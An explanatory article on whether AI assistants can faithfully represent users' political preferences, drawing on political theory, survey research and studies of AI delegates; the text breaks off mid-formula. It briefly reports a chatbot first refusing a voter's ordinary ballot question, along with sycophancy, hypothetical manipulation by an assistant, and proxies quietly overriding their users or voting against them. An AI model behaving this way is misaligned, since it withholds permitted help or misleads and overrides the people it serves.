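# Can AI assistants faithfully represent people's political values and preferences?

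## What would it mean for an AI assistant to represent someone's politics?

An AI assistant, such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, is a system built on a language model that answers questions, gives advice or acts for a user. Most people use assistants for work, study and household tasks, but some also ask them how to vote, and a few writers expect them one day to cast votes on people's behalf. In the everyday sense, an assistant represents someone's politics faithfully if its advice or votes follow from what that person wants, rather than from its developer's preferences or biases in its training data. The main difficulty is defining what a person wants.

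Mia Taylor, a voter in Los Angeles County, photographed a 2026 primary ballot with dozens of local contests and asked Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, "So, who do I vote for here?" Claude at first refused to answer. Taylor, a self-described liberal Democrat, then asked for links to well-regarded progressive groups and for help with strategic voting. This time Claude linked to voter guides and described each race in detail. Taylor also wanted to keep Spencer Pratt, a Republican, out of the top two in the mayoral race. Claude recommended voting for the incumbent, Karen Bass, over Nithya Raman, a member of the City Council. Pratt lost, and Bass and Raman advanced to the general election, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Who should I vote for?*, a reprint of a New York Times article.

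That short exchange combined jobs that go wrong in different ways. Advising on a vote means matching a person's views to candidates or parties, and the voter can still ignore the advice when marking the ballot. Voting on the person's behalf removes that check. It requires an AI delegate, an agent set up to vote or speak as one particular person would, and if the delegate votes wrongly, the wrong vote is counted.

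An assistant can also choose what the user reads. By linking to progressive voter guides, Claude also determined which arguments Taylor would see, and a reader cannot easily notice an omission. Yamil Velez, a political scientist at Columbia University, told the same newspaper that current tools probably favour candidates who are more vocal in the local press and on social media, since their views are easier to find. Campaigns have begun publishing more material in formats that suit chatbots, such as bullet points. Finally, an assistant can analyse policy by working out what a measure would do, such as who would pay a new tax or how many homes a zoning change would add. The answer can depend on a hidden assumption, which is a choice of fact, value or method that changes the result and that the user never sees.

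### How a language model comes to give political answers

A language model begins as a very large set of adjustable numbers. Developers give it text from books, websites and other sources, have it repeatedly predict the next fragment of a word, and adjust the numbers after each attempt to make the correct fragment more likely. The resulting model can continue almost any text in almost any political voice. Further training turns it into an assistant. People write sample answers for it to imitate, then people or other models rate competing answers, and the developer adjusts the numbers to make answers like the highly rated ones more likely. This training produces habits such as refusing to name a candidate. It also produces a default stance (the position a model takes on an issue when it has no information about the user) and sycophancy (a tendency to say what the user seems to want to hear).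 The numbers normally stay fixed during a conversation. The output differs between users because the model receives different text. That text consists of the developer's standing instructions, which users rarely see, any notes saved from earlier chats, and the conversation so far. Taylor's second request succeeded because it changed that text.

### What there is to represent

Values are general commitments, such as equality, personal freedom or respect for tradition. A policy preference is a position on a particular measure. People who share a value may prefer different policies because they disagree about facts. Two voters who both care most about poor families can disagree about the minimum wage if one expects it to raise incomes and the other expects it to reduce employment. An assistant that knows only a user's values must therefore make its own factual assumptions to work out which policies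 the user would support. If it knows only the user's policy positions, it must guess at the values behind them whenever a new issue comes up.

Preferences also vary in strength, meaning how much an issue matters to the person. The German Longitudinal Election Study, an academic survey that 7,337 people answered after the 2025 federal election, measured strength separately from position. *Hi Gemini, Who Should I Vote For?* (2026) describes how respondents placed themselves on a scale from 1 to 11 on taxes and social services, immigration and climate change, then rated each issue's personal importance from 1 to 5. Two voters could both stand at 9 on immigration, near the restrictive end, and at 2 on climate, near the end that puts climate protection ahead of growth. If one rates immigration 5 for importance and climate 1, and the other does the reverse, a good adviser might recommend different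 parties to them even though their positions are identical.

Economists separate stated preferences, which people report when asked, from revealed preferences, which an observer infers from what they do. Adam Johnson, a graphic designer in West Virginia, spent hours going through a midterm ballot with ChatGPT, and NPR's *People are asking ChatGPT to help them decide how to vote* (2026) reproduces parts of the conversation. Johnson usually votes Republican, but chooses a Democrat or a third party when the Republican candidate belongs to the Make America Great Again movement. Johnson also leans left on immigration. A program given only the party labels of those past votes would classify Johnson as a somewhat erratic Republican and miss the rule that explains them. Clicks are even weaker evidence, because a system that learns from them also influences what people click on next.

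### Delegates and trustees

If an assistant has a record of a user's wishes, should it simply carry them out? People have long asked the same question about political representatives. In November 1774 Edmund Burke, newly elected to the British Parliament for Bristol, spoke after a fellow member who had promised to put the voters' will above his own. Burke granted that constituents' wishes should carry great weight and that a member should put their interests before his own comfort. But he said a member also owed them his judgement, and "he betrays, instead of serving you, if he sacrifices it to your opinion". Lawmaking, he argued, is a matter of reason as well as will, and binding instructions settle a question before anyone has debated it, leaving the decision to people hundreds of miles from those who hear the arguments. He added that Parliament is the assembly of one nation, so the member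 for Bristol serves the whole country. Burke lost support in Bristol after backing freer trade with Ireland and relief for Catholics, both unpopular there, and withdrew from the contest for the seat in 1780.

Political scientists later called the two sides of this dispute the delegate and trustee roles. A delegate does what people say they want, while a trustee does what they judge to be in those people's interests. An AI assistant could take either role, but only part of Burke's case for the trustee applies to it. His appeal to the good of the nation does not apply, because a personal assistant serves one user. His claim that the representative knows more can still apply, because an assistant can process the full text of a ballot measure that its user has only skimmed. But Burke's voters could read his speeches and remove him, whereas a user may never learn that an assistant has substituted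 its own judgement for theirs. Researchers have begun to test this possibility by experiment. Even a strict delegate needs some judgement. Taylor supplied the goal of stopping Pratt, but the choice of Bass over Raman to achieve it depended on a forecast about other voters.

Hanna Pitkin, in *The Concept of Representation* (1967), argued that each side captures only half of what representation means. Representing people means making them present in some sense while they are literally absent, which a representative cannot do while ignoring their wishes altogether. A representative must also act for them rather than only relay their messages. Pitkin defined representation as "acting in the interest of the represented, in a manner responsive to them". On this view, a representative may depart from people's wishes, but not persistently, and only for a reason that is based on their interests and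 can be explained to them.

Pitkin also distinguished standing for people, as a portrait or a statistical sample does, from acting for them, as a lawyer does. A model that predicts a person's survey answers stands for that person. It might predict those answers very accurately and still act badly on a question the person has never considered. An AI delegate that voted without telling its user would fail Pitkin's test of responsiveness even if its predictions were good, because the user would have no chance to object.

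### Whether there is a fixed preference to copy

Delegates follow a person's wishes and trustees may overrule them, but both roles assume that the person has wishes. Survey researchers have doubted for sixty years that most people have settled wishes on most issues. Philip Converse's *The Nature of Belief Systems in Mass Publics* (1964) used interviews with the same Americans in 1956, 1958 and 1960. On a typical issue, only about thirteen people in twenty took the same side in two successive interviews, compared with the ten expected by chance. Answers were least stable on whether to leave electric power and housing to private business. Answers four years apart matched about as well as answers two years apart, though they would have matched less well if people had been gradually changing their minds. Converse concluded that a small group held firm opinions on that question and that everyone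 else answered more or less at random.

John Zaller's *The Nature and Origins of Mass Opinion* (1992) gives a gentler account of the same instability. In this account, people hold many conflicting considerations and base their answer on whichever come to mind when the interviewer asks. As an invented example, suppose a woman holds ten considerations about a new tax, six in favour and four against. When asked, she recalls three at random and answers with the majority. Of the 120 ways to draw three considerations from ten, 20 contain three favourable ones and 60 contain exactly two (15 pairs of favourable ones, each with one of four unfavourable). She therefore supports the tax with probability 80/120, or two thirds. Her answers in two interviews will match with probability (2/3)² + (1/3)² = 5/9, so she will appear to switch sides 44% of the time without having changed her mind.

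The wording of a question can change the answers people give. In *The Effect of Question Wording on Public Support for Government Spending* (1989), Kenneth Rasinski compared versions of a question in a long-running American survey. More than six in ten respondents thought the government spent too little on "assistance to the poor", but only about a quarter, at most, thought it spent too little on "welfare". Those two phrases may bring different programmes to mind, but in the experiment in Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman's *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice* (1981), the options were the same in substance. Faced with a disease expected to kill 600 people, 72% of participants chose a programme that would save 200 for certain over a gamble with the same expected result. When the certain programme was described as "400 people will die", 22% chose it. An AI assistant has to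 choose some wording when it asks users for their views, and that choice may affect their answers.

Later research suggests that people's political views are more stable than their answers to single survey questions. In *Mass Political Attitudes and the Survey Response* (1975), Christopher Achen reanalysed the kind of data Converse had used and argued that much of the instability came from vague questions rather than from a lack of real opinions. In *The Strength of Issues* (2008), Stephen Ansolabehere, Jonathan Rodden and James Snyder averaged each person's answers to many questions in one broad area, such as the government's role in the economy, so that random errors cancelled out. The averages were far more stable than single answers and, with enough questions, almost as stable as party loyalty, the most stable political attitude that surveys measure. Psychologists have also found that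 opinions people reach through careful thought last longer than those they pick up in passing. So people do seem to have durable values and general outlooks that an assistant could represent, as well as durable opinions on issues they have thought through. This helps an assistant that matches a voter to a party more than one that votes on a single ballot measure, where there is only one answer and nothing to average.

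It also follows that a person's own consistency limits how faithful any copy can appear. Say that someone gives their more usual answer to a yes-or-no question with probability *p*. Two interviews then agree with probability

*r* = *p*² + (1 − *p*)².

A delegate that doesn't know the person's state of mind on the day does best by always giving their usual answer, which matches a fresh interview with probability *p*. Converse's thirteen in twenty means *r* = 0.65. If everyone is equally changeable, solving the equation gives *p* ≈ 0.77, so a perfect delegate would score 77%. If instead 30% of people never waver and the other 70% answer by coin toss, *r* is still 0.30 + 0.35 = 0.65, but no delegate can beat 65% on average. A delegate that scores 65% could therefore be perfect or twelve points below the best possible score, and finding out which would require several interviews with the same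 people. Genuine changes of mind also lower *r*, and a good delegate should follow them.

### Informing, persuading and manipulating

If people put their answers together on the spot, an assistant that talks with them first helps shape those answers. Some of that influence is harmless. Suppose a user asks about a proposed sales tax to pay for buses. The assistant informs the user if it states the rate, the routes the tax would fund and the groups that would pay most. It persuades if it argues openly that better buses are worth the money, giving reasons the user can examine and reject. It manipulates if it has learned from earlier chats that the user feels guilty about an elderly parent, and slips in a remark that people who vote no are abandoning the old.

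Manipulation is influence that works by bypassing or exploiting a person's reasoning, often without the person noticing. Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum, in *Online Manipulation* (2019), treat concealment as central to manipulation. But manipulation doesn't have to be hidden, since the guilt-laden remark about the bus tax would still be manipulative if the user saw through it. Selective information is harder to classify. Whether a list of six true drawbacks and no benefits informs, persuades or manipulates depends on whether the user thinks it covers both sides.

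This matters even if an assistant has no agenda of its own. Rafael Batista, a researcher at Johns Hopkins University, told NPR that a chatbot might select material that reinforces a user's existing leanings, making the user more confident but no better informed. Johnson had noticed the same thing and described ChatGPT as "just kind of a people pleaser".

### How many people ask

Few people use assistants in this way so far. Van Green (2026), in *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information*, reported that 8% of US adults were using chatbots for information about the midterm elections. The figure comes from a Pew Research Center survey of 5,273 adults from 12 to 18 October 2026. *Pew finds 8% of U.S. adults use AI chatbots for election information* (2026) gives the breakdown. Among these users, 76% looked for candidates' positions, 71% checked claims they had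 come across elsewhere, and 40% (about 3.2% of all US adults) wanted suggestions on how to decide whom to vote for. Use was higher among people under 50 (11%) than among older adults (4%).

Figures are higher when surveys ask more broadly about using chatbots for political information. Caucusai's *Who's Asking AI About the 2026 Election?* (May 2026) reports that 15% of registered US voters planned to seek political information from chatbots. Verasight's *Views on AI in elections* (2026) polled 1,000 US adults in March, and 56% said they never used chatbots to inform themselves about politics, which leaves 44% who sometimes do. The same poll found that 63% were uncomfortable with using a chatbot to help pick a candidate, with little difference between Republicans (59%) and Democrats (63%). The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* estimates that 13% of eligible British voters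 used chatbots for political information around the 2024 general election.

Chatbots are still minor gatekeepers for news. The Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026) puts weekly use for news at 10% across the countries it covers, up from 7% a year earlier, and only 1% of people call chatbots their main source. About a third of people who get news from chatbots ask for summaries, and a third ask whether a source is reliable, so they are relying on chatbots to do some of the evaluating as well as the searching.

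Records of actual conversations are consistent with the surveys. Zu (2026), in *Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence*, found political content in 3.9% of 4.30 million conversations from 2023 to 2025, using a broad definition that included help with an official form. Most of these users wanted information or a draft, and few stated an opinion. The conversations came from public collections, so the percentage does not describe AI users in general. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026) reports a field experiment before the 2026 midterms in which a keyword search identified 1,501 of 202,521 conversations (0.74%) as being about the elections. The search would miss some indirect questions.

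These shares are small, but they are probably not spread evenly across the ballot. Several voters told NPR that they relied on chatbots for lesser races, where news coverage is thin and users have the least to check an answer against.

### The case for personal AI proxies

Some writers want assistants to do much more. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Be Your Personal Political Proxy* (2025), an excerpt from Nathan Sanders and Bruce Schneier's book *Rewiring Democracy*, makes the fullest case. It argues that representative democracy exists because citizens cannot all take part in every decision, but that it passes very little information from citizens to the people who decide for them. Voters choose between candidates who differ on a few headline issues, and the winner works out the rest. A proxy that had learned a person's views from past votes and conversations could convey much more. It would answer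 for its user when the evidence was clear and ask when it was not. Ballots could then be more frequent, include hundreds of questions and offer more than yes or no. In the most radical version, millions of proxies would debate and vote in a vast legislature.

The two authors also expect gains in fairness. Poorer citizens vote less often, and minorities scattered across districts can go decades without a representative of their choosing. If everyone had an equally good proxy, both groups would count for more. To the objection that letting a machine decide is strange, they answer that people in complex societies already leave most decisions to institutions they never see. Voters' experience gives some support to the practical side of the argument. Rikki Powers, a Baltimore Democrat, told The Philadelphia Inquirer that preparing to vote had taken about 20 hours the last time and one hour with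 Claude. Asked about the risks, Velez pointed out that most people would never have spent hours on research.

Sanders and Schneier warn that a proxy might misread its user, lean towards the views of the company that built it, or be hacked. To reduce misreading, they propose that the proxy predict the user's answer to a new question, ask the user, and learn from its errors how often it needs to ask. That is a sensible safeguard for a person who already has an answer. In the debating legislature, if the proxies are bound by their users' existing views, their debate cannot change any votes, but if argument can move them, they have become trustees in Burke's sense.

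According to the AI Frontiers excerpt, the most basic objection is that people form preferences through education, discussion and debate, so citizens who left the arguing to their proxies might stop forming any, or come to accept the proxy's version of their views as their own. Checking with the user does not remove this worry. On Zaller's account, someone who has never thought about a measure will still answer the proxy's question, based on whatever the question brings to mind, and the proxy chooses the wording.

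## How well can a model predict how a particular person would vote?

Sanders and Schneier's proxy has to predict its user's answer to a new question before it can decide whether to ask them. Researchers have tested such predictions on several thousand people by collecting their real answers or votes, hiding some from a model, and counting how many it predicts correctly. The results range from little better than guessing to nearly as reliable as the people themselves. They depend largely on what information the model has about each person, the type of question, and how the researchers measure accuracy.

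### Three ways to build a delegate

The simplest AI delegate predicts a person's vote from demographics. A developer gives the model a short description, such as "a married 58-year-old woman with a college degree who lives in rural Ohio", and asks how she would vote. The model makes more or less the same prediction for everyone who fits the description.

A delegate can also work from what the person has said or done before. The developer adds old survey answers, past votes or a long interview transcript to the model's prompt, without changing the model. Researchers often call the result a digital twin, meaning a copy of one real person.

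The most laborious method is fine-tuning, which means training the model further on examples of people's choices. The examples usually come from many people, so the model learns which opinions tend to go together. Fulay, Demir and colleagues (2025) point out in *Shareholder Democracy with AI Representatives* that a model fine-tuned only on environmental and social questions might do worse on other subjects.

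### What a score has to beat

A delegate that matches 70% of its user's answers may or may not be useful, depending on how well simpler methods do. Random guessing gets about half of yes-or-no questions right. If 70% of voters favour a measure, a program that answers yes for everyone scores 70% on it without using any information about individual voters. Predicting that each person agrees with their preferred party on everything is often more accurate, and a delegate that cannot beat this method is no more useful than a party label.

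The upper benchmark for a model's predictions is the person's own consistency, which researchers measure by asking the same questions again, typically after two weeks. Many then divide the model's score by the person's score, which produces a higher number.

### An early test in Brazil

A 2024 study by Gudiño, Grandi and Hidalgo used the party line as its baseline. The study is reprinted as a chapter of Gudiño-Rosero's thesis, *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026). During Brazil's 2022 presidential election, a website called Brazucracia showed volunteers pairs of proposals from the programmes of Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva and Jair Bolsonaro and asked them to pick one. 267 people made 8,719 choices among 67 proposals, or about 33 each. The researchers fine-tuned six models on the choices of half the participants. Each model then predicted the other half's choices from facts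 such as age, sex, education, location and political leaning.

The best model, LLaMA-2 7B, was right 76.7% of the time, and three others scored about 70%. For left-wing participants choosing proposals from Lula's programme, the party-line rule was right 71% of the time, and every model was right at least 80% of the time. The models beat the rule in 21 of 24 comparisons across all models and political groups. They were also right between 65% and 77% of the time when both proposals came from the same candidate, where the rule makes no prediction.

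But the models had never seen earlier choices by the people they were predicting. They could only learn what people of a certain description tend to choose, and which proposals almost everyone likes. The party-line rule ignores popularity, so a model can beat it without knowing much about the individual. The models were also more accurate for left-wing and college-educated participants. Some models changed their answers when the order of the two proposals was swapped, in some cases more than 30% of the time. All six models date from 2024 or earlier, so their scores are now mostly of historical interest.

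### Two hours of conversation

Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, gave the model much more information about each person. An AI interviewer spoke with each of 1,052 US adults for about two hours about their life story and their views on society, and the transcripts average about 6,500 words. Participants also answered the General Social Survey, a long-running questionnaire on politics, religion, family and trust in institutions, and repeated it two weeks later. The researchers then had a model predict each person's answers to 150 questions from that survey, after removing questions that overlapped with the material the model had read. The current version of the study uses Claude Opus 5.5, a model from 2026.

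| Method | Answers matched | Divided by people's own consistency | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 35% | 44% | – |
| Most common answer | 59.3% | 75% | 0% |
| Demographics | 60.4% | 76% | 5% |
| Other survey answers | 69.3% | 87% | 50% |
| Interview | 69.4% | 87% | 50% |
| Interview and survey answers | 72.8% | 92% | 67% |
| Fine-tuned model with both | 75.2% | 95% | 79% |
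| The same people two weeks later | 79.5% | 100% | 100% |

The third column divides each score by 79.5%, so the delegate with both kinds of information gets 72.8/79.5 = 92%. An earlier version of the study became known for a figure of 85%, which *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025) explains was also a ratio of this kind. Dividing this way makes weak methods look better than they are, since giving everyone the most common answer already scores 75%. The last column instead shows how much of the gap each method closes between that answer's raw score (59.3%), which requires no knowledge of individuals, and people's consistency with themselves (79.5%). The same delegate closes (72.8 − 59.3)/(79.5 − 59.3) = 67% of it.

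On that measure, a person's own words improve predictions far more than demographics, which hardly help. The interviews could also have been much shorter, since accuracy fell only from 69.4% to 67.1% when Park and colleagues deleted a random 80% of each transcript. The transcripts stated the answer to about one question in ten and gave the model a basis for inferring the answers to about four in ten more. For example, the model could infer that a full-time student probably has no supervisor at work.

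The delegates' attitudes were still too predictable from their ideology. Among the real participants, the average correlation between an attitude and the person's overall ideology was 0.26, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. It was 0.57 among delegates given only demographics and 0.38 among those given interviews and survey answers. Such delegates would tend to miss the views that set Adam Johnson, the West Virginia voter who leans left on immigration, apart from other Republicans. The extra information also did not improve predictions of how people would behave in games with real money, where every prompted delegate did about as well as a program that assumed average behaviour. People's statements about themselves seem to predict their later statements better than their behaviour.

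### When more information hardly helps

Peng and colleagues got far more discouraging results. They built twins of people who had each answered more than 500 questions on personality, reasoning, spending and background, then gave both the people and their twins 19 new studies measuring 164 outcomes. They scored each twin by how close its answers were to the person's. On a scale from 1 to 7, a twin that answers 6 when the person answers 5 is off by one step out of six, so it scores 1 − 1/6 = 0.833. Random answers averaged 0.629, and a model that knew nothing about the person averaged 0.734. With demographics the average was 0.746, and with all of the person's answers it was only 0.748.

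However, twins can come close to each person's answer without capturing how people differ. Suppose two people rate themselves 2 and 4 on some scale. Twins that answer 3 and 3 are off by one point each, and so are twins that answer 3 and 5, but only the second pair puts the two people in the right order. Correlation measures this. It averaged 0.08 for the model with no personal information, 0.145 with demographics and 0.20 with all the available information, and it was lower on political questions than on others. The long questionnaires therefore helped the twins distinguish between people, but only slightly. Newer models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, were not clearly better.

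Park and colleagues probably did so much better partly because the information their model was given more closely matched what it had to predict. Their delegates used survey answers to predict other answers to the same survey, while Peng's twins used personality tests and pricing questions to predict things like whether someone would share a particular news article. Kinzinger and Hartmann (2026), in *Synthetic Personalities*, found a similar result to Park's using a large German household survey. They built twins of 500 people and tested them on 183 held-out survey questions. The best closeness score was 78.8%, not far from Peng's, but the best correlation was 0.59, about three times Peng's. Adding more past answers helped, though the gains shrank after the most informative three quarters, and raw answers worked better than a written summary of the person. If a closer match does improve predictions,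 a record of someone's votes on earlier ballot measures should be more useful to a delegate than a personality test.

Opinions closely tied to party are also easier to predict. *Silicon Sampling via Cross-Survey Transfer* (2026) reports accuracy above 60% for such opinions, including judgements of the government's performance, and between 40% and 60% for matters that depend less on party loyalty, such as political participation and the economic outlook. A delegate therefore tends to be most accurate on questions where knowing the person's party would already be enough to predict the answer.

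When a model knows too little about someone's views on an issue, it falls back on its default stance. Peng and colleagues found that the fully informed twins were closer to the model's generic answers than to the people they were copying. A similar pattern appeared on Habermolt, a public platform where AI delegates join discussions on their users' behalf. In *Habermolt*, Low, Duys and colleagues (2026) compared opinions that delegates wrote unsupervised with opinions they wrote after interviewing the user on the topic. On a measure of textual similarity where 1 means identical, the unsupervised opinions averaged 0.745 and the interview-based opinions averaged 0.649. In one discussion, 36 of 54 unsupervised opinions opened with the same phrase. Longer user profiles did not make the opinions more distinctive. The size of the difference is uncertain because only 33 opinions came from topic interviews,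 but the result suggests that a delegate should ask about the issue at hand even if it already knows its user well.

### Votes for candidates and votes on long ballots

Most of these tests concern opinions, but models do better at predicting votes in two-party elections. Qi, Majumdar and Pournaras (2026), in *AI Alignment for Digital Democracy*, used the American National Election Studies, an academic survey of voters, for the presidential elections of 2012, 2016 and 2020. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 each person's race, gender, age, education, ideology and interest in politics, and asked whether that person had voted for the Democrat or the Republican. For 2020, its answers matched 84.8% of 5,141 reported votes. Llama 3.1 8B, a small and much older model, matched 85.8%. Because both models were given each voter's ideology, much of this accuracy may come from predicting that liberals voted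 for the Democrat and conservatives for the Republican.

Accuracy drops sharply when the ballot offers many options. *Generative AI voting* (Majumdar, Elkind and Pournaras, 2024) used older models and found an average match of 84.5% for the same three presidential elections. It also covered a 2023 vote in the Swiss city of Aarau on how to divide a public budget among local projects. Voters could spread ten points over the projects they liked. The researchers compared how people and models ordered the projects, two at a time, and found an average match of 5.7% for the real vote and 28% for a simpler trial ballot. The long ballots that Sanders and Schneier imagine would look more like Aarau's than like a presidential race. *Hi Gemini, Who Should I Vote For?* examines a different task, matching voters to parties.

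### A Stanford class trains its own delegates

The people in these studies supplied data but had little say in how researchers used it. A real user could teach a delegate, correct it and argue with it. Fulay and colleagues suggest trying such delegates on shareholder votes. Companies hold these votes on questions such as climate policy, and investment funds usually vote on behalf of millions of savers whose opinions they do not know. When the fund company Vanguard let savers choose a voting policy in a pilot programme, only 2% of those eligible signed up. Researchers can also ask shareholders how they would vote on real proposals and compare their answers with the delegate's choices.

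*Training AI to Govern for Us* (2026), by a Stanford instructor with Piper Fleming and Madeleine Mayhew, describes a 2026 class in which thirty undergraduates taught AI agents to vote as they would. Before the class, the students voted yes or no on ten real shareholder proposals without knowing that these votes would later serve as a test. Each student then spent a session teaching an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small and inexpensive model. The system saved the student's answers in a file and inserted them into the agent's instructions, with no fine-tuning.

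The students soon did more than answer questions one by one. After about twenty questions, one noticed that the agent kept returning to topics she had already covered, and asked it for ten rapid-fire questions that it expected her to find hard. It asked about gun control and healthcare. Another told the agent to challenge his answers, which turned the interview into a debate. A third answered only five questions, but explained at length what reasoning the agent should use, which evidence it should trust and when his rules didn't apply. A fourth let the agent lead and then asked what it had assumed about him. It replied that he wanted transparency rather than restrictions, a principle he recognised as his own but had never put into words. A fifth had the agent write a statement of her values based on the newsletters she subscribed to.

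On average, the agents matched 62% of the students' votes. The agents for the student who asked for hard questions and the student who asked for a debate got all ten right. The majority answer would be a better baseline than the one the account uses, the 50% expected from coin flips. If the students had split 65 to 35 on a typical proposal, an agent that always gave the more popular answer would have scored 65%.

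The two perfect scores could be luck. An agent that is right 62% of the time gets ten votes out of ten with probability 0.62¹⁰ ≈ 0.0084, or about 0.8%. Among 30 such agents, the chance of no perfect score is 0.9916³⁰ ≈ 0.777, and the chance of exactly one is 30 × 0.0084 × 0.9916²⁹ ≈ 0.197. That leaves about 2.6% for two or more. (The account puts the odds for coin flips at about 1 in 4,600, which fits 22 agents better than 30. With 22 agents, 2.6% becomes 1.5%.)

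Luck is therefore an unlikely explanation for the perfect scores if all the agents were equally accurate, but they probably weren't. If half had been right 74% of the time and the other half 50%, the average would still have been 62%, and the chance of two or more perfect scores would have been about 17%. The result is some evidence that a few agents were better than the rest, but much weaker evidence that hard questions or debate work as training methods, because each perfect score came from one student and ten votes. The instructor also wants repeated tests before drawing conclusions about either method.

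### Delegates that did not know what mattered

In the next session, the class put the agents into a simulated legislature. Each agent had 100 tokens and could make statements, vote, and buy or sell votes on the three proposals that had divided the students most. The software enforced every deal. Students could watch their agents' reasoning but could not intervene.

One agent sold its vote on the proposal its student cared about least and spent the proceeds on the two he cared about more. The student said this was the part of the run that best fitted his preferences, though the instructor could not rule out a fluke. But another agent voted against all of its student's preferences and gave no clear reason. A third switched sides on the proposal that mattered most to its student, who wondered whether she had taught it her opinions but not how firmly she held them. Many agents paid for votes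 that were already going their way.

Almost none of the agents had learned how strongly their students felt, what they would trade away or where they would refuse to compromise. Yes and no answers do not contain this information, so a delegate could score 100% on the ten proposals without it. The agents also had little reason to spend their tokens carefully, because the tokens were worth nothing outside the game.

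An agent's negotiating style can also matter. In *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents*, Anthis, Burke and colleagues (2026) ran 5,947 discussions in which agents for invented people divided a budget among four priorities. They measured each person's influence by the overlap between the budget that person wanted and the one the group adopted. If someone wants a split of 40, 30, 20 and 10 and the group settles on 25 for each, the overlap is 25 + 25 + 20 + 10 = 80%. People had more influence if they told their agents to write longer messages, cooperate less or state their preferences in numbers. Agents based on Claude Opus 5 had more influence than those based on the other four models, and agents based on Mistral Large had less. This suggests that people with the same views could get different results because they wrote different instructions or had a different model, which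 could work against Sanders and Schneier's hope that proxies will give poorer citizens an equal voice.

The same researchers then had 746 real people try three procedures: personally joining a discussion with AI agents, sending an agent to speak for them, and giving their views to a single AI that wrote the policy. Most preferred to join the discussion themselves, and sending an agent ranked second. Sending an agent closed 68% of the gap in satisfaction between the single AI and direct participation, and 82% of the gap in perceived fairness.

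### What errors do to a collective vote

A delegate that is wrong 38% of the time, like the average Stanford agent, would be a poor representative for any one person. A large electorate of such delegates could still reach the right result. Suppose 55% of voters support a measure and each delegate has a 38% chance of reversing its user's vote, whichever side the user is on. The delegates then record

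0.55 × 0.62 + 0.45 × 0.38 = 0.341 + 0.171 = 51.2% support.

The majority still wins, but its lead shrinks from 10 points to 2.4. That lead is enough to preserve the result in an electorate of millions, where random errors almost exactly balance out. With only 1,000 voters, chance alone would reverse it about one time in five.

One-sided errors are more dangerous. Suppose the delegates misread 15% of supporters as opponents but read every opponent correctly. Recorded support is then 0.55 × 0.85 = 46.8%, and the measure fails. These delegates produce the wrong outcome despite getting about 92% of all votes right, a worse result than that of the delegates who are right only 62% of the time but produce the correct outcome. An accuracy score doesn't show this problem because it treats errors in either direction the same.

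Some studies rely on errors in individual predictions cancelling out when the predictions are combined. In the Brazilian study, the choices of a random 5% of participants accounted for about 30% of the variation in how popular the proposals were among all 267 participants. Adding a model's predictions for more participants raised this to about 75%. Neruda, Bakoš and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models as Implicit Sociological Models*, used OpenAI models to estimate party support for 3,880 Czech survey respondents from ten facts about each person. They assumed that individual predictions would be noisy, but the totals came close to the official result of the 2021 election. The models' training data ran to at least October 2023, so it may have included information about that result.

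Qi and colleagues examined the direction of the errors and found that many do not cancel out. In the 2020 data, Claude put the Democratic share 10.6 points too low among men and 3.5 points too high among women. It made men too Republican and women too Democratic in all three elections, and exaggerated the gap between them about threefold. When the researchers gave it only a voter's gender, it assigned every man to one candidate and every woman to the other. These errors partly offset each other, so the national total for 2020 was off by only 3.1 points, but that would still have been enough to turn a Democratic win with 53% of the two-party vote into a defeat.

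Asking Claude several times does not help, because it gave the same answer in all five runs for more than 99% of voters. Telling it not to under-represent the voter's racial or ethnic community made its predictions worse. The 2020 error for Native Americans (the smallest group, with 89 voters) grew from 12.4 to 25.8 points. Leaving gender out of the description cut the largest gender error by 42% without a significant loss of accuracy. But leaving out race moved Claude's estimate of the Democratic share among Black voters from within a point of the truth to 18.5 points below it.

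### Whether fairer voting rules help

How a community counts votes can also make errors more or less harmful. In the Aarau study, Majumdar and colleagues compared the projects that won under human votes with those that won under AI votes. The usual counting method funds the most popular project, then the next most popular, until the money runs out. Equal shares, a proportional method that Aarau used, gives each voter an equal part of the budget and funds a project if its supporters can pay for it together.

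The method of equal shares can tolerate mistakes by AI delegates. Suppose 100 voters share €100,000, so each controls €1,000, and 40 of them want a garden that costs €5,000. Each of the 40 would pay €125. If the delegates misread the preferences of 15 of them, the other 25 can still fund the garden at €200 each, provided they haven't spent their money elsewhere. Under the usual method, losing 15 votes might push the garden below rival projects and out of the budget.

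The winners under human and AI votes matched by 69.9% on average with equal shares and a similar proportional method, 31.6% higher than with the usual method. AI delegates did more to restore the result of a full turnout when they represented people who were likely to abstain than when they represented randomly chosen voters.

Some of the advantage arises because equal shares funds more projects and cheap projects tend to win whoever votes, so two lists of winners will overlap more even if the votes behind them differ. When the researchers compared equal numbers of winners, the advantage fell from 31.6% to 22.8%. The evidence also comes from a single city. In later work with Qi, two of the researchers add that random mistakes tend to cancel out when votes are counted, but errors that run in one direction within a group remain. A proportional rule also needs several winners, so it offers no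 protection in a presidential race or a yes-or-no referendum.

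## Do chatbots recommend the party that fits a voter's views?

A delegate tries to reproduce the choice its user would make, while an adviser has to work out which party comes closest to the user's opinions, even if the user has never considered voting for it. Websites called voting advice applications have done this for years, using a published rule to compare a visitor's questionnaire answers with the parties' positions. According to Free Systems' *AI Is A Shitty Political Advisor*, an essay by the Stanford political economist Andrew Hall, the Dutch site StemWijzer drew nearly 7 million users in the week before the 2017 election, and Germany's Wahl-O-Mat drew over 21 million in 2021.

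Voters now ask chatbots the same question, but chatbots have no published rule for answering it. In tests in Germany, Hungary, the Netherlands, Denmark and Japan, chatbots favoured some parties and rarely suggested others that fitted just as well or better. The German results were the most encouraging, since the chatbots would have matched just over half of voters with a party closer to their views than the one they had voted for.

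### How a voting advice application finds a match

A common rule adds up a voter's disagreements with each party, giving more weight to the issues the voter cares about most. Political scientists call the result congruence:

congruence with party *j* = −Σ *wᵢ* × |*xᵢ* − *zᵢⱼ*|

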